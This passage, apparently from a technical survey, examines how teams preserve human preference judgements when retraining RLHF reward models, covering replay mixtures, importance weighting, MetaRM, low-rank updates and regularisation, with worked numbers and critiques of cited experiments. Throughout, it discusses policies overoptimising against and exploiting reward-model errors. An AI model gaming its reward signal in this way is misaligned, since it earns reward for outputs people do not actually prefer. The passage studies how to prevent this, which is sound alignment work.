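$$q = 0.3\lambda + 0.9(1-\lambda) = 0.9 - 0.6\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$ the reward model predicts that 78% of people would choose A, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it predicts 60%. Both predictions put A ahead, though most people prefer B. The prediction drops below 50% only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3. The team that concatenates never has that much human data, which is already down to 50% of the mix after the first round.

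More generally, if people choose A with probability $p_h$ below one half and machines with probability $p_m$ above it, replay restores the human order only when

$$\lambda > \frac{p_m - 0.5}{p_m - p_h}$$

If only 10% of people choose A, a weight of one half cancels the 90% machine preference for A, and any higher weight restores the human order. If 45% of people choose A, the weight has to exceed 0.89. Replay is therefore much better at preserving strong human preferences than close ones, and close ones probably become more common as the policy's outputs improve.

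Even a weight too small to restore the human order reduces A's margin. Machine labels alone would give A a margin of 2.2 points. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the margin is 1.3, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 0.4, so the policy gains less reward from outputs like A. Replay also limits the margins produced by hard self-labels, which would otherwise keep growing. If the reward model labels these pairs itself and always picks A, $\lambda = 0.2$ holds the margin to about 1.8.

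All of this assumes that the human and machine labels cover the same kinds of pairs. When they don't, which is often, replay is much weaker than $\lambda$ suggests.

### Keeping all the data, a sample, or only the latest round

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test of which data to keep. Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges.

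In each round the gold model labelled one pair of answers for each of 1,000 instructions. A new reward model trained on the comparisons for five epochs (complete passes through the data), and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Four rounds with a single random seed took about 35 hours on one high-end processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18 hours.

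They compared three ways of building the reward model's training set. Concatenation kept every comparison from every round. Sampling drew equally from all rounds but kept the total at the size of one round. The latest-only option used only the newest comparisons. By round four, concatenation used 4,000 comparisons and each of the others used 1,000.

Concatenation produced the highest gold scores. Its lead was clearest for policies between 50 and 200 nats from their starting point, and the same ranking had already appeared in round two. In the first round, gold scores became negative beyond about 200 nats, but all three options avoided this. Sampling did only slightly better than the latest-only option. For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds.

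Wolf and colleagues also tried sampling with no repeated prompts. It helped a little between 100 and 250 nats, so repeated prompts don't explain why sampling fell short.

These results are not strong evidence that old comparisons anchor a reward model, because concatenation and sampling use the same mixture. In round four, each draws a quarter of its pairs from each round, and they differ only in how many pairs they use. Concatenation's lead over sampling therefore comes from having four times as much data. Comparing sampling with the latest-only option shows what old data contribute at a fixed size, and that difference was small. It is also the least certain result, since the latest-only runs had four random seeds where the other experiments had eight.

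It still makes sense for a team in the same position to keep all its labels if they are good. Wolf and colleagues did not compare 4,000 fresh pairs in round four with 1,000 from each round, which would have tested whether old pairs have any special value.

Their set-up also leaves out the problem that replay has to solve when people label only the first round. The gold model labelled fresh comparisons in every round, so old and new labels came from the same source and never conflicted systematically. When a machine labels the later rounds, concatenation adds the machine's mistakes along with its data and dilutes the human comparisons. Concatenation could still work best under those conditions, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it.

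In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues consider whether such a loop must converge. They use a result from performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. Under certain conditions, the result guarantees convergence to a reward model that retraining would leave unchanged. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. PPO generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in rewards can produce a very different policy.

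Replaying a fixed share of the original comparisons should make the retraining loop more stable, although Wolf and colleagues don't make this point. If a share $\lambda$ of the training data never changes, a shift in the policy's outputs changes the overall mixture by only $1-\lambda$ times as much, or half as much when $\lambda = 0.5$. But the loop can settle on a wrong judgement, so stability doesn't guarantee that the reward model still reflects human preferences.

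### Restarting the reward model or continuing from the last one

A developer also has to choose which weights each round's training starts from. Wolf and colleagues started every reward model from the same base checkpoint with a new, random scoring layer. Bai and colleagues likewise trained new reward models in each cycle. Wolf and colleagues did not test the alternative of continuing from the previous round's reward model, so the case for either choice rests mostly on reasoning and indirect evidence.

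A restarted reward model trains on human and machine-labelled pairs mixed together, so no dataset has the advantage of coming last. Restarting also discards the errors in last round's weights, but errors in the stored labels remain, and the restarted model will learn them again. Restarting takes more compute, because it makes sense only if the reward model then trains on all the data. Over ten equal rounds, concatenation with restarts processes 55 rounds' worth of pairs, while continuing on new data alone processes ten.

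Continuing to train the existing reward model takes less compute than starting over, and it need not cause forgetting if the original human comparisons are replayed. The drawback is that the same model trains on those comparisons repeatedly. If a team starts with 20,000 human pairs and replays all of them in four later rounds, the model will have trained on each pair five times.

Large reward models seem to tolerate very little repetition of their training data. *Llama 2* reports that Meta trained its reward models for one epoch because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes more severe overfitting, with reward models memorising their training data so readily that performance collapsed on a second epoch. Wolf and colleagues trained for five epochs without reporting anything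 similar, possibly because their reward models were so small.

Memorisation also weakens the anchor, and this can't be seen in the training loss. When the model ranks a human pair correctly by a margin $m$, the slope of the loss is $1-\sigma(m)$. For a memorised pair with a margin of 4, the slope is 0.018. A new pair with a margin of zero has a slope of 0.5, so it affects the weights about 28 times as strongly. A team could set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and still have almost all of the learning come from machine labels.

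If training on new data shrinks the reward margin on a memorised pair, replaying that pair produces a larger gradient again. But the model can then reduce the loss by relearning that particular pair, without recovering the general judgement behind it. Only human comparisons kept out of training would show whether it had recovered that judgement.

Wolf and colleagues compared starting points for the policy, and their results show a limit to what replay in the reward model can do. With sampled comparisons and a policy restarted from its original checkpoint, gold scores improved every round. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, under the same sampling rule, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. The continuing policy had overoptimised early, and better reward models did not reverse this. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave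 steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

### Replay against self-labels

Replay has to do more when the new labels come from the model itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* with a method called DICE. It starts with a policy already trained with DPO and uses DPO's implicit score, measured over the latest round of training, as the reward.

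For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. DICE subtracts a length penalty from each answer's score, then labels the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one. It builds a training set of 9,600 pairs, taking a share $\gamma$ from the comparisons used in the original DPO training and the rest from the new self-labelled pairs. The policy trains on this mixture for 300 steps, and the next round starts from the resulting policy. Chen and colleagues took the idea of mixing old and new pairs from experience replay, a technique in reinforcement learning and continual learning that mixes stored examples with recent ones. They expected that training on self-labels alone would reinforce the model's existing preferences and make it forget what it had learned from the original comparisons.

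They varied $\gamma$ with two policies, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, both in per cent.

| Share replayed | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 0.10 | not tested | not tested | 27.55 | 39.1 |
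| 0.25 | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 0.50 | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that replaying an intermediate share of the old data works best. The low scores at the bottom of the table show that replaying only old data is a poor strategy, but the benefit of some replay over none is much less clear. For Zephyr, replaying half the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.8 points, but replaying a quarter lowered it by a point, which is hard to explain except as noise. On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals for no replay and half replay overlap. For Llama 3, the best share was 10%, which improved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points and left the Arena-Hard score unchanged.

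Chen and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 needed less replay because it generated better data. That is consistent with the mixed loss, in which the right weight depends on how often the new labels are wrong. A value of $\lambda$ that works for one model may therefore work poorly for another, or for the same model a few rounds later.

The Zephyr runs are weak evidence that replay matters more as rounds accumulate. Replay made almost no difference after one round, when the scores were 18.88 without it and 19.03 with half the data replayed. The table appears to show the better of two rounds for each setting. If so, the run without replay did not improve in round two, while the run with replay rose to 20.71. Training on old data alone scored 13.40 after the first round and 4.58 after the second, a drop that the table leaves out.

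Chen and colleagues also tested how well replay handles a systematic bias. Without the length penalty, DICE's score strongly favoured long answers, and the answers it labelled as better were 1,031 characters longer on average. Replaying half the data raised the first-round win rate from 13.32% to 15.92%, but did not shorten the policy's answers, which averaged 2,600 characters compared with 2,570. The length penalty alone raised the win rate to 18.88% and cut the average to 2,109 characters. When the new labels are all biased in the same direction, correcting that bias directly works much better than diluting it with old data.

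Replaying old comparisons did not prevent a drop in round three either. Zephyr's score fell from 20.71% to 14.02% and Llama 3's from 27.55% to 20.61%. Chen and colleagues suspect that using the same prompts in every round partly caused the drop.

The paper describes the replayed comparisons as human preference data, but they come from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI. AI models also judged the results, so the experiment doesn't measure agreement with people.

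### What laboratories do with old comparisons

Published accounts from AI companies mostly describe keeping old comparisons, though they rarely include an experiment that isolates the effect. Meta first trained Llama 2's reward models on about 1.5 million open-source comparisons while it collected its own. More than a million of these came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so they were very different from chat data. Meta still kept them once its own data arrived. *Llama 2* explains that the old sets did no visible harm and might stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites this practice as the precedent for its own algorithm, which trains each round on the original data and all the batches collected so far.

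Meta tuned the mixture separately for its two reward models. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, together with equal parts sampled from the safety and open-source data. The safety model used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data particularly improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. Safety labels carry little information about those pairs, so a little helpfulness data could add information without contradicting the safety labels.

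Meta also found forgetting in the policy. Up to the third version, each new policy trained only on the best outputs from the version before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at composing rhyming lines in poems. The team then added top-scoring outputs from all earlier versions and reports a considerable improvement, but gives no figures. Meta later relied more on new data for at least one part of its training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO training that mainly uses the most recent batches of preferences.

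Nie and colleagues describe a later case from the same company, its character models. They add each new batch of human comparisons to the reward model's training data.

Cohere controls the order of its training data as well as the mixture. It first trains its reward model on about 4 million lower-quality pairs relabelled by an ensemble of reward models, then on about 350,000 high-quality pairs with labels that reflect how strongly people preferred one answer. Ensembles also supply some of the labels in this final stage, but Cohere moves a pair back to the first stage if the ensemble's label contradicts the human annotation.

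The final stage has only 8% of the pairs, but its batch size is 16, compared with 1,024 in the earlier stage. If those sizes are accurate, the final stage makes about 22,000 updates and the earlier stage about 4,000. The final stage's peak learning rate is about a thirteenth as high. The labels are soft, and even the most trusted pairs have a target of 0.999 rather than 1, which stops their margins from growing beyond about 6.9 points.

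Models tend to favour what they learned last, so a reward model trained on human comparisons after machine labels is more likely to forget the machine labels, which is preferable. This order would help less in a loop whose human comparisons are all old, because the reward model would finish each round on outputs that the policy no longer writes. Cohere reports 92.7% accuracy on RewardBench but no comparison with a single mixed stage, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

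### Why replay protects old judgements more than new ones

Forgetting happens mainly because the old comparisons are missing from training, so even a small amount of replay may prevent it. Outside reward modelling, Meta found that fine-tuning Llama 3 only on short texts made it markedly worse at handling long ones. Making long-text examples 0.1% of the mixture gave the best results on both. The short texts didn't contradict the long ones, so a small share of long examples was enough.

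A machine label that contradicts human preference is a different problem, because the human data then have to outweigh it. On new kinds of output there may be hardly any human data to do so. Suppose confident, fluent answers with wrong figures make up 1% of the original human comparisons but 20% of the new machine-labelled ones. If $h$ and $n$ are those two shares, the human share of the loss on such pairs is

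$$\frac{\lambda h}{\lambda h + (1-\lambda) n}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ this comes to 4.8%, even though half of the training data comes from people. If 30% of people and 90% of machine labels favor the wrong answer, as before, the reward model predicts that 87% of people would choose it. To make the reward model rank the answers as people do, the team would have to raise $\lambda$ above 0.975, and the model would then learn almost nothing from new outputs.

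Reward models generalise, so human comparisons about one sort of answer can influence scores for another, but the loss doesn't require this. Chen and colleagues give a version of this argument for policies. Suppose a policy assigns probability $p$ to a bad answer that never appears in a fixed dataset. Training can drive the loss on the dataset to zero by suppressing only the rejected answers that do appear, without changing $p$. The best answer then has a probability of at most $1-p$, however many rounds of training follow. Similarly, a reward model can rank every replayed pair correctly and still overrate an answer the policy has only just learned to write.

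The original comparisons tend to lack the pairs that matter most for reinforcement learning. When Bai and colleagues plotted their reward models' scores for the outputs in each dataset, the original comparisons contained relatively few high-scoring outputs. The later data, which came from selected outputs and newer policies, contained many more. Replaying the original set reteaches the reward model to tell poor answers from decent ones, but it helps much less with choosing between two very good answers, or between a very good answer and one that only looks very good.

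Measurements from Meta fit this account. As Nie and colleagues added new batches of human comparisons to the training data, the reward model's accuracy on earlier batches held steady or rose slightly. On batches it had not yet trained on, its accuracy was only about 55–60% for finished conversations and 50–55% for live ones. Accuracy on each batch improved once that batch was added.

Llama 2's helpfulness reward model shows a similar gap, agreeing with people on 72.0% of Anthropic's older helpfulness comparisons and 63.2% of Meta's own. Part of that difference may be because Meta's annotators often had to choose between answers of nearly equal quality.

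A team can therefore expect replay to preserve what its reward model had already learned, with little overhead and no new labels. Raising $\lambda$ is a crude way to strengthen this effect, because it increases the weight of every human pair equally, including the many that look nothing like the policy's current outputs. Importance weights instead give more influence to the human pairs closest to those outputs.

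## Reweighting the original comparisons for new outputs

An importance weight multiplies the loss on a human comparison by the probability that the current policy would write that pair, divided by the probability under the policy that wrote it. The human labels stay the same, and no machine-generated labels are added. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this long-established statistical technique to reward models and called the result OCRM.

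### The weight of a pair

The developer wants a reward model with a low loss on pairs that the current policy $\pi$ would write, but has human labels only for pairs from an earlier policy $\pi_0$. The probability of a recorded comparison is the probability of the prompt, times the probabilities of the two outputs, times the probability that people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$. A change of policy affects only the probabilities of the outputs, so everything else cancels in the ratio:

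$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}$$

If the current policy $\pi$ is three times as likely as $\pi_0$ to write the chosen output and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's loss is multiplied by six. Over many pairs from $\pi_0$, the average weighted loss approaches the average unweighted loss on pairs from $\pi$.

Computing $w$ requires the probability that $\pi_0$ assigned to each output. Exact weights therefore can't be computed for comparisons of text written by people or unknown models, which would exclude the Stack Exchange pairs that Meta used for Llama 2. Weighted Preference Optimization, an earlier variant of DPO, avoids the problem by using only the current policy's probability. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the original policy was equally likely to write every output.

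A team with several policies in use could weight the comparisons toward all of them together. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a paper on advertising systems, does this by weighting logged data toward a mixture of candidate policies and training one shared reward model.

### Why more old data does not help

Ackermann and colleagues argue that unweighted training is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the right answer even with unlimited data. It approaches the best reward model for the old policy's outputs, which may not be the best one for the current policy's.

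Suppose a reward model can learn only how strongly people favour the longer of two answers. When both answers are short, 80% of people choose the longer one, but when both are long, only 30% do. If 90% of the original pairs are short, the reward model learns a preference of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% for length. If the current policy writes long pairs 80% of the time, the correct figure for its outputs is 40%. Another million pairs from the old policy would leave the estimate at 75%, but weighting the original short pairs by about 0.22 and the long ones by 8 lowers it to 40%.

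The argument holds only if the reward model can't fit human preferences everywhere. A model that could learn "longer is better, up to a point" would get both kinds of pair right without weights, given enough of each. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no available reward model fits human preferences exactly, which is reasonable, but modern reward models are far more flexible than the one in this example. The theory doesn't establish how large the resulting error is in practice.

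### When a few pairs take most of the weight

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because some pairs count for much more than others. The effective sample size gives the number of equally weighted pairs that would be about as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 human comparisons have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 995 and their squares to 25,247.5, so the effective sample size is 995² / 25,247.5, or about 39. The ten heavy pairs have just over half of the total weight, so one wrong label among them affects 5% of the total. If a developer used these pairs as a test set, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with 2.8 points for 1,000 equally weighted pairs.

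Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error of weighted training that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. The bound's sampling error term shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes a hundred times as many pairs.

Language models produce much more extreme weights than in this example, because the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the current policy makes every token 5% more likely, a pair of 50-token outputs gets a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. At a KL divergence of 20 nats, a typical output from the current policy is nearly 500 million times as likely as it was under the original policy, so hardly any of the original pairs will contain outputs like it.

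To control the noise, Ackermann and colleagues first replace $w$ with a relative weight that can't exceed 10, then raise it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or 1.0023, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still keeps about 90% of its weight. This keeps the effective sample size close to the full dataset, but it also leaves the training almost unweighted. They describe raising to this power as taking roughly a geometric mean of the single-token ratios. For their 106-token outputs, a geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.01, ten times the one they use.

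### What OCRM achieved

OCRM trains the policy in stages of 100,000 samples. Before each new stage, it retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, weighted for the current policy. It also resets the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the start of that stage rather than from the original policy.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short AlpacaFarm instructions. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of outputs that this model scored above reference answers.

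| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Instructions | Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Only the first row is an average over three random seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano both provided the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Total training time increased modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes.

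These are large gains for weights that barely differ from 1, and another experiment suggests that most of the improvement comes from changing the KL penalty's reference point. In a single run on summaries, ordinary training scored 59.6%. Changing the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so the new reference point accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The rest could come from the weights, or from replacing a reward model whose errors the policy had learned to exploit. A run with retrained but unweighted reward models would separate these two explanations, but Ackermann and colleagues don't report one.

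*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a bigger effect on the summary task, where adding OCRM raised a weak baseline from 21.0% to 57.6% in one run. But it describes OCRM as retraining the reward model on the current policy's outputs, which the original method does not do, so the two papers' results may come from different procedures.

### MetaRM's alternating update

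MetaRM uses new outputs without comparing their probabilities. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, noticed that as policy training progresses, a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different answers to the same prompt. They measure how well it separates $k$ new answers $s_1, \dots, s_k$ by

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r(x,s_i) - r(x,s_j)|\big)$$

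which rises as the gaps between scores widen. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled answers from the current policy and compute $J$.
2. Make a trial change to the reward model's weights in the direction that increases $J$.
3. Compute the usual cross-entropy loss on a batch of original human comparisons, using the trial weights.
4. Take the gradient of that loss, go back to the weights from before the trial, and apply the gradient to them.

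The method discards the trial change, so only the human comparisons update the reward model directly. The new answers affect how much weight each comparison gets.

Dou and colleagues say that the update favours human pairs that also help the reward model tell new answers apart. In the simplest case, where only the final scoring layer changes, the update instead favours pairs whose margins the trial change reduces. Take two human pairs that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 1. If the trial change raises the first margin to 1.5, the slope of its loss falls from 0.27 to 0.18. If it lowers the second margin to 0.5, the slope rises to 0.38, so the second pair now counts about twice as much as the first. Actual trial steps are much smaller. This weighting could still be useful, since it trains the reward model to keep its human rankings while its scores spread out. In a full network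 the internal representations also change, which may produce the effect that Dou and colleagues describe.

In their experiments, they used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and retrained the reward model each round using the same human comparisons and fresh outputs from the policy. Human evaluators then compared the policy's answers to 100 prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

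| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 17 | 54 / 30 |
| 2 | 63 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 57 / 31 |
| 3 | 72 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| 4 | 68 / 5 | 65 / 12 | 77 / 16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 / 19 |

Win rates rose for three or four rounds and then fell. With 100 prompts, a win rate of 70% has a margin of error of 9 percentage points, so a single drop is weak evidence of a real decline. But win rates dropped on all three tasks, and those judged by GPT-4 fell in the same rounds. Dou and colleagues conclude that the method has an upper limit that depends on the task.

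The best round also beat ordinary PPO in the human evaluation, by 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. That comparison favours MetaRM, because the best round could be identified only afterwards and came after several rounds of policy training. It is hard to tell how much the alternating update contributed without a run of equal length that used ordinary reward models.

The reward model was about as accurate on held-out original comparisons as with ordinary training, which suggests that it forgot little. On new outputs, Dou and colleagues checked only that the scores were more spread out. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models in a new setting with labelled pairs, and measuring spread can't replace that test because $J$ ignores which answer scores higher. If the reward model prefers the fluent wrong answer about the Electoral College, widening the gap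 between its score and the correct answer's score also increases $J$.

### Learning from unlabelled policy outputs

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) describe an earlier method, Reward Learning on Policy. They train a reward model and policy in the usual way, retrain the reward model using the policy's outputs, and then train a new policy against the retrained reward model. Only one of the method's two versions adds labels.

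The version without labels treats two of the policy's answers to the same prompt as two views of the same thing. While the reward model continues to fit the human comparisons, an extra loss term rewards internal representations that keep what the two answers share and discard what differs. Lang and colleagues intend this to remove superficial detail, but the answers can also differ in quality, so the term could remove information the reward model needs to judge them. Only the human comparisons counteract this, and they come from older outputs.

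The second version adds machine judgement. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and a separate language model groups answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, the method takes the answer in that group that the old reward model scores highest and labels it as better than a random answer from outside the group. The label therefore depends on the old reward model's scores and on the assumption that the most common answer is the best one.

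These labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the reward model simply ranked two answers. The method rejects most open-ended prompts because their answers rarely agree with each other. For example, it accepted a request for synonyms of "tenacious" but rejected one for a short biography of a scientist.

In the human evaluation, ordinary PPO won 55.1% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, compared with 56.5% for the version without labels and 57.4% for the version with machine labels. If each figure comes from all 805 test prompts, its margin of error is about 3.4 points, so neither gain over PPO is clear. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the version with machine labels, it did worse than PPO on summaries, at 57.1% against 62.9%.

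*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) also works on the representations, but matches those of old outputs with those of new ones. Part of the network learns to tell the representations of labelled outputs from those of the current policy's outputs, while the reward model learns to make the two indistinguishable and to fit the human comparisons. On a test of when to answer and when to refuse possibly harmful questions, repeating this training after every pass of PPO improved the policy faster than keeping the reward model fixed.

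They also give an example of how matching can fail. Suppose people label the odd one out in lists of fruit that contain one vegetable. A reward model can fit every label by learning to choose whatever isn't a fruit. If it then matches those lists with new lists of vegetables that contain one fruit, it will apply the wrong rule and choose a vegetable.

### Outputs that nobody compared

Importance weights are defined only for outputs that the original policy had some chance of writing, a condition that *Beyond IPS* states explicitly. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models always meet this condition because they give every possible text a probability above zero. This helps very little with a finite dataset, which may contain no examples of a rare output. If a kind of pair made up one in 100,000 of the original policy's pairs and 20% of the current policy's, its correct weight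 would be 20,000. But a set of 20,000 comparisons from the original policy would have an 82% chance of containing no such pairs to weight.

The effective sample size can't reveal this gap, because it depends only on the pairs in the dataset. The average raw weight is a better warning. It should be close to 1, as it was in the example with ten heavy pairs, and it would drop to about 0.8 if the dataset had no examples of a kind that makes up 20% of current pairs. After a long training run, the average would probably be near zero, because the original pairs cover so little of what the policy now produces.

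Reweighting and matching can influence how a reward model generalises to outputs that nobody compared, but there are no human judgements of those outputs to check the result against. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes in its theory between more preference data, which improves the fit on the training distribution, and data from closer to the policy's outputs, which can reduce the mismatch between that distribution and the outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already proposed handling inputs unfamiliar to the reward model by either detecting them and deferring to a person or widening the training data until it covers them.

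## Regularising a new reward model toward earlier ones

People have judged only some outputs, but a reward model trained on their comparisons can score any output. Regularisation uses an earlier reward model to limit how far its successor moves, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \mu D(r, r_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the new comparisons, $D$ is the distance between the refreshed reward model $r$ and the earlier one $r_{\text{old}}$, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the distance penalty. With $\mu = 0$, the reward model learns only from the new labels, and with a very large $\mu$, it stays a copy of the earlier one. A developer can measure the distance between weights, predictions or internal activations, or can restrict the direction of each training step. The developer also has to choose which earlier model to measure from,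 which matters a great deal after several rounds of retraining.

### Why absolute scores are the wrong thing to match

The simplest distance is the squared difference between the two models' scores for the same output. Suppose the refreshed model scores every output exactly 5 points higher than the earlier one did. No preference changes, because Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on margins, but the squared score penalty is 25 for every output. A penalty on margins,

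$$D_{\text{margin}} = \Big(\big[r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big] - \big[r_{\text{old}}(x,A)-r_{\text{old}}(x,B)\big]\Big)^2$$

is 0. With $\mu = 0.1$, the score penalty would add 2.5 to the loss, while the cross-entropy loss of pure guessing is only 0.69. Training would mostly go into restoring an arbitrary zero point. A team that restarts its reward model each round is especially exposed to this, since a new scoring layer has no reason to settle on the old zero point.

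The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in a related method for policies. It splits each reward into an average for the prompt and an advantage for the answer, and shows that the average drops out of the training target, so the method doesn't need to estimate it.

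Unlike accuracy, a margin penalty changes with the scale of the rewards. Doubling a margin of 2, for example, gives a penalty of 4. But every other two-point move gives the same penalty. A move from 4 to 6 raises the predicted preference from 98.2% to 99.8%, while a move from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73% and reverses the ranking. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.02 for the first move and 0.46 for the second. A penalty on predicted probabilities therefore concentrates on rankings that might flip, but it does little to stop large margins from growing, and the policy's reward grows with them.

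### Distance between weights

A penalty on the squared distance between old and new weights requires a stored copy of the earlier model but no old data. It is applied during training, whereas weight averaging combines reward models after training. The penalty's weakness is that it treats every weight as equally important. If the scoring layer includes a constant term, raising that term by 5 adds 25 to the penalty without changing any preference, while a tiny change to another weight might reverse thousands of rankings. R2M is an extreme case because it freezes the main body of its reward model, which amounts to an unlimited penalty on most weights and none on the rest.

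Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own price:

$$D_{\text{EWC}} = \sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{old},i})^2$$

The factor $F_i$ measures how strongly the earlier model's predictions on its old comparisons depend on weight $i$. A pair with margin $m$ and predicted preference $p = \sigma(m)$ contributes $p(1-p)$ times the squared derivative of $m$ with respect to that weight. The constant term in the scoring layer does not affect any margin, so its $F_i$ is zero and the penalty does not restrict it.

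The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.018 at a margin of 4, so the comparisons that the earlier model predicted most confidently, including any it had memorised, contribute about 14 times less than close ones. This is reasonable for small changes to the weights, which barely alter a confident prediction. But when the weights change a lot, the ones used to predict the clearest human judgements have the least protection.

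### Low-rank updates

*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) restricts the form of the update without penalising its size. It freezes the earlier reward model and adds to each hidden layer's weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. At rank 16, the setting used in the paper, the two thin matrices have 8,192 in total.

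They applied this to robots. In one simulated task, an arm that can already close a drawer has to learn to do it from the right. They retrained the reward model on a few hundred new comparisons, trained the robot's policy against it, and measured the return (the total reward) on both the original task and the new style. The table compares low-rank updates with ordinary retraining of all the weights, with and without the original comparisons. Higher returns are better, so negative returns are better the closer they are to zero.

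| Task and number of new comparisons | Measure | Low-rank updates | All weights, new data only | All weights, old and new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer, 200 | Original task | 3,576 | 2,971 | 2,432 |
| Close drawer, 200 | New style | −94 | −18 | −29 |
| Close drawer, 400 | Original task | 4,622 | 3,412 | 3,663 |
| Close drawer, 400 | New style | −3.9 | −10.7 | −3.0 |
| Press button, 200 | Original task | 1,044 | 210 | 1,035 |
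| Press button, 200 | New style | −13 | −22 | −4.9 |
| Press button, 400 | Original task | 1,825 | 1,290 | 1,638 |
| Press button, 400 | New style | −4.4 | −7.4 | −11.9 |

Low-rank updates retained more of the original task than retraining on new data alone in every row of the table. But on the drawer task with 200 comparisons, they also learned much less of the new style, so part of their apparent retention is slower learning. The figures average five runs that varied widely. Low-rank updates have no consistent lead on style over replay, which retrains with the old data included, but they don't need the old data.

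Marta and colleagues also measured how far each refreshed reward function had moved from the original on the drawer task, using a distance designed to ignore differences that don't change which policy is best. Low-rank updates moved it by 0.216, replay by 0.311 and ordinary retraining by 0.327. On a real four-legged robot trained to follow a person on one side, the low-rank version reached its goal in 65% of 20 trials, and the ordinarily retrained version in 10%.

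None of this shows that the method keeps human judgements, because the earlier reward models had not learned any. Marta and colleagues generated the comparisons from programmed reward functions with an error rate of about 10%, and the new style comparisons also came from programs.

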